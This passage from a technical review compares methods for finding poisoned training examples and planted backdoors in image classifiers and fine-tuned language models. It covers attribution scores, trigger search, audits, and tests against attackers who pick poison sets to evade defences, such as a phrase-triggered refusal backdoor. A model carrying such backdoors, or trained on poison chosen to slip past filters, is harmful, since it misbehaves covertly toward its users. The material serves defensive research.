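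If a backdoor works, $g$ is low with no poisoned images and high with all of them, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so there would be no reason for a detector to flag the planted trigger instead.

The detection method has five steps.

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small CIFAR-10 models for each experiment.
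2. For each image $j$, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on $j$ from the list of images in the training half. Its weight $W_{ij}$ estimates how much including image $i$ raises the margin on $j$.
3. Search for the group $G$ of $p$ images, out of $n$, with the highest value of

$$\sum_{j \in G}\Big[\sum_{i \in G} W_{ij} - \frac{p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}\Big]$$

4. Repeat the search for several values of $p$, because the defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned. An exact search is infeasible, so each one starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the value rises.
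5. Score each image by how often it ends up in the winning groups, remove the 10% with the highest scores and retrain.

The expression in step 3 is the support that members of the group give each other, minus the support within an average group of the same size. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 images contains ten poisoned images, each of which raises the margin on the other nine by 0.05, and 100 similar images of trucks, each of which raises the margin on every other truck by 0.005. A poisoned image and a truck receive about the same total support (0.45 and 0.50). However, the poisoned group has a value of about 4.5 and a group of ten trucks has a value of only about 0.4, because most of a truck's support comes from outside its group.

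Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks. The table gives the accuracy on triggered images for four of them, where high accuracy means the defence removed the backdoor. Inverse self-paced learning, a defence, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean inputs.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
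|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, altered images, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, unaltered images, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight settings. But it left part of the backdoor in place when the poison was ordinary, correctly labelled images with a trigger added, which is where its assumption is least plausible. The strongest-feature method restored accuracy to between 83% and 85% in every setting.

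Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, and many of the removed images were clean. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, only 750 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, so removing 5,000 discards at least 4,250 clean ones.

The assumption failed in one setting, a dirty-label attack with 2,500 poisoned images. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 of them, enough for a full-strength backdoor, so adding one more did not strengthen it and the estimated strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues compared the estimated strengths with the true list of poisoned images using the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. The AUROC was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised it to 99%. A defender has no such list and would have to try several fractions without knowing which one had worked.

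A very small, well-chosen poison set could cause the opposite problem. In Muhamed and colleagues' greedy search for a refusal backdoor, the ASR was 76% with four examples and 0% with two. A random half of the data contains all four only one time in 16, so most of the defender's models would have a weak backdoor or none. The defender might still learn something from the margin, since it can change before the ASR does.

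### Searching the fine-tuning data of a language model

Few defenders can train a language model 100,000 times, so researchers usually score examples with a single trained model. How well this works depends mostly on what the defender already knows.

Defenders get the best results when they have already caught the model misbehaving. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced RepT in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* to compare a triggered prompt and its bad response with every training example. RepT represents each prompt and response by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that state at the start of the response, then ranks the training examples by cosine similarity. They fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. On average, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. With standard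 influence functions, only 3% to 5% of the top 100 were poisoned, no better than picking at random.

The poisoned examples were easy for RepT to find because every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger as the test prompt. A defender who had worked out the trigger could have found them with a text search. RepT is more useful when the defender has a bad response but can't tell which part of the prompt caused it. The experiment measured only retrieval and did not test whether deleting the examples and retraining removes the backdoor.

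*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a few training examples that people have confirmed as harmful. The researchers hid 97 harmful conversations, none with a trigger, among about 41,700 others. A safety classifier picked out fewer than 200 suspects, which people then checked. The method ranked the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient matched those of the confirmed cases. About half of the top 100 were harmful, so the search found just over half of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the rest. Some of those it found may have been the confirmed cases themselves, since they came from the same dataset.

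WildGuard, a specialised safety classifier, did almost as well on this dataset (46% of its top 100) and slightly better on a second one. But removing the examples that Pan and colleagues' method chose made the retrained models safer than removing those WildGuard chose. On the second dataset, a Llama 3 model retrained after filtering with their method gave unsafe responses to 1 of 20 harmful test prompts (5%), compared with 3 of 20 (15%) after filtering with WildGuard.

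Harmful examples are harder to find when harmless data resembles them. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that these methods perform substantially worse when the clean data includes safe answers to harmful requests. Developers often add such answers on purpose.

A defender may know what kind of harm to look for without having an example of it. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied attacks on models that summarise documents. They could measure each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents because the attacks had no trigger, so the damage appeared on ordinary documents. The 20% of training examples with the largest influence, in either direction, contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples. If 500 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, this shortlist would hold about 440 poisoned examples and 1,560 clean ones.

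Thota and Nilizadeh then ran separate checks for reversed sentiment, toxic language, false facts and demographic bias. After these checks, 85% to 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The checks would miss any other kind of harm. Thota and Nilizadeh also suggest that defenders without clean documents could treat low-influence examples as clean. This would be risky against an attacker who chose poison for its low influence.

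Defenders get the weakest results when they try to assume almost nothing. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, planted 1,000 poisoned examples among 50,000 used to fine-tune a small model. Li computed each example's influence twice, the second time after adding words meant to reverse the meaning of the text. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, so the method flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps the same sign. It flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected in a random sample of that size.

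Retraining without the flagged examples still brought the model's predictions back to near normal, although 977 poisoned examples remained. Perhaps the 23 that were removed mattered most, but the attack was also weak, having raised the overall share of positive predictions only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge, yet chose the 100 test inputs with the highest concentration of trigger words. In a second test, on mathematics problems with 1% of the data poisoned, Li used the first 100 test problems instead. Fifteen of the 100 top-ranked training examples were poisoned, and removing all 100 eliminated the backdoor.

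Scores that take less computation can rank poisoned examples as the least suspicious. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) treated high loss as suspicious and reported AUROCs of 0.03, 0.00 and 0.00 on three tasks. Nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one, so reversing the ranking would have found almost all of them. Turner and colleagues had caught mislabelled images by looking for a poor match with the label, but their classifier had trained only on trusted data, whereas the BenchDoor model had already spent two epochs learning the backdoor. A defender has to know whether the scoring model has learned the backdoor before deciding whether to inspect the examples with the highest or lowest loss.

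Comparing examples as a group can also reveal poisoned text. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned responses formed compact clusters because they all expressed the same malicious output, while clean responses were scattered. Filters that judge examples one at a time can miss effects spread over many examples, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*.

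### Attacker and defender on the same case

In Muhamed and colleagues' full-scale refusal attack, the attacker knows the trigger phrase, needs only nine poisoned examples and can test candidate sets by measuring how often a trial model refuses triggered prompts. The defender receives 909 examples and a model that behaves normally unless the phrase appears.

Even if a detector catches every poisoned example and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones, its usefulness depends on how much data the defender has to search.

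| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Clean examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal attack | 9 of 909 | 9 | 50% |
| The same poison in a larger fine-tuning set | 9 of 100,009 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Pretraining data for a 13-billion-parameter model | 250 of about 155 million | 1.55 million | 0.02% |

The second row holds only if the attack survives the extra clean data. This is plausible for some attacks, since Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data had little effect on the ASR, including when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The defender has to do more work in each successive row, while the attacker's work stays the same.

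An easier way for the defender to find this backdoor is to sort the responses by similarity. All nine poisoned examples have the same response, so sorting would expose them quickly. A target that allowed varied responses would leave a fainter pattern.

The defender can also experiment on the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that trying candidate triggers one by one can recover backdoors whose trigger is a single token. The refusal trigger is a longer phrase, which makes blind search infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows $10^{20}$ four-token sequences. Access to the training data narrows the search, because a fixed trigger phrase has to appear in the poisoned examples. The defender could collect the phrases that recur in the data, add each one to harmless prompts and check whether the model refuses.

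*ToxScreen* warns that some high-scoring candidate phrases are general jailbreaks, which can make a model misbehave even if it has no planted backdoor. Testing a phrase on the original model, before fine-tuning, would help to distinguish these jailbreaks from backdoor triggers. Once the defender has a real triggered response, they can use a method like RepT to search for the remaining poisoned examples, then retrain without them to check whether the backdoor is gone.

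This approach fails when the trigger is a condition instead of a phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks in which the trigger is a whole task, such as writing verse, and the model inserts a name or sentence chosen by the attacker into its answers. The auditor has only the fine-tuned model and the original one, with no training data, and works in two stages.

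1. Compare the two models' predictions for the next token on 141 kinds of task, and keep the three tasks on which they differ most.
2. Sample answers to those tasks, and look for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 216 poisoned models from two families. Detection became more reliable as the attack grew stronger, and there were few false alarms on clean models. The auditor needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. Because the threshold is 60%, the audit will usually miss a backdoor with a lower ASR. It would probably also miss the refusal attack, because none of the audit's prompts would contain the trigger phrase.

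### Testing defences against a capable attacker

Developers usually test defences against randomly chosen poison. Muhamed and colleagues argue that such tests simulate an attacker far weaker than a real one could be, since the attack success rate (ASR) in their experiments ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were poisoned.

In the small-scale refusal test, the average random set had an ASR of 4%, and the set SAILS found had 72%. A defence that blocked half of all triggered refusals would lower the ASR of the average random set from 4% to 2%, and the developer might conclude that the threat was negligible. The same defence would leave an ASR of 36% against the set SAILS found.

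Even an attacker who picks sets of examples at random and keeps the best one benefits from more trial runs. If the ASRs of random sets followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A report that gives only the poisoning rate therefore omits much of what determines the attack's strength. It should also state how the attacker selected examples, how many trial runs they used, how closely those runs resembled the victim's training, and how many random seeds the results cover, since a defence can appear to work by luck with a single seed.

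The strongest set without a defence may not be the hardest one to defend against. The ASSET detector, for example, caught more of one selected poison set than of a random one. A demanding test would let the attacker choose the set with the defence in place:

$$S^{*} = \underset{S \subseteq P,\ |S| = k}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{ASR}_D(S)$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_D(S)$ is the attack success rate that remains after defence $D$. Muhamed and colleagues suggest a version of this in which the search penalises sets that a text filter would flag, but they have not tried it. Thota and Nilizadeh did test their defence against attackers who adapted to it, including one who used poison with only moderate influence. The share of poisoned behaviour that the defence removed fell from 85% to between 78% and 82%.

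It is sometimes implausible that an attacker could run hundreds of realistic trials. SAILS begins with 500 training runs, while Souly and colleagues' main pretraining experiments involved 72 models. Nobody outside a large developer could pretrain a big model 500 times to choose 250 documents, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test their method on pretraining. An attacker who practises on a different model also loses most of the benefit of SAILS.

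The assumption is more realistic when the victim fine-tunes a public model, which the attacker can download, or uses a commercial fine-tuning service, which the attacker can also use. Muhamed and colleagues used such a service in their attack on Kimi-K2.5 and needed only 200 runs.

Yang and colleagues' coverage method lets an attacker choose which examples to poison without any trial runs. It takes less than a minute and clearly beat random selection on image classifiers, so tests of a defence for image models could include it as a minimum.
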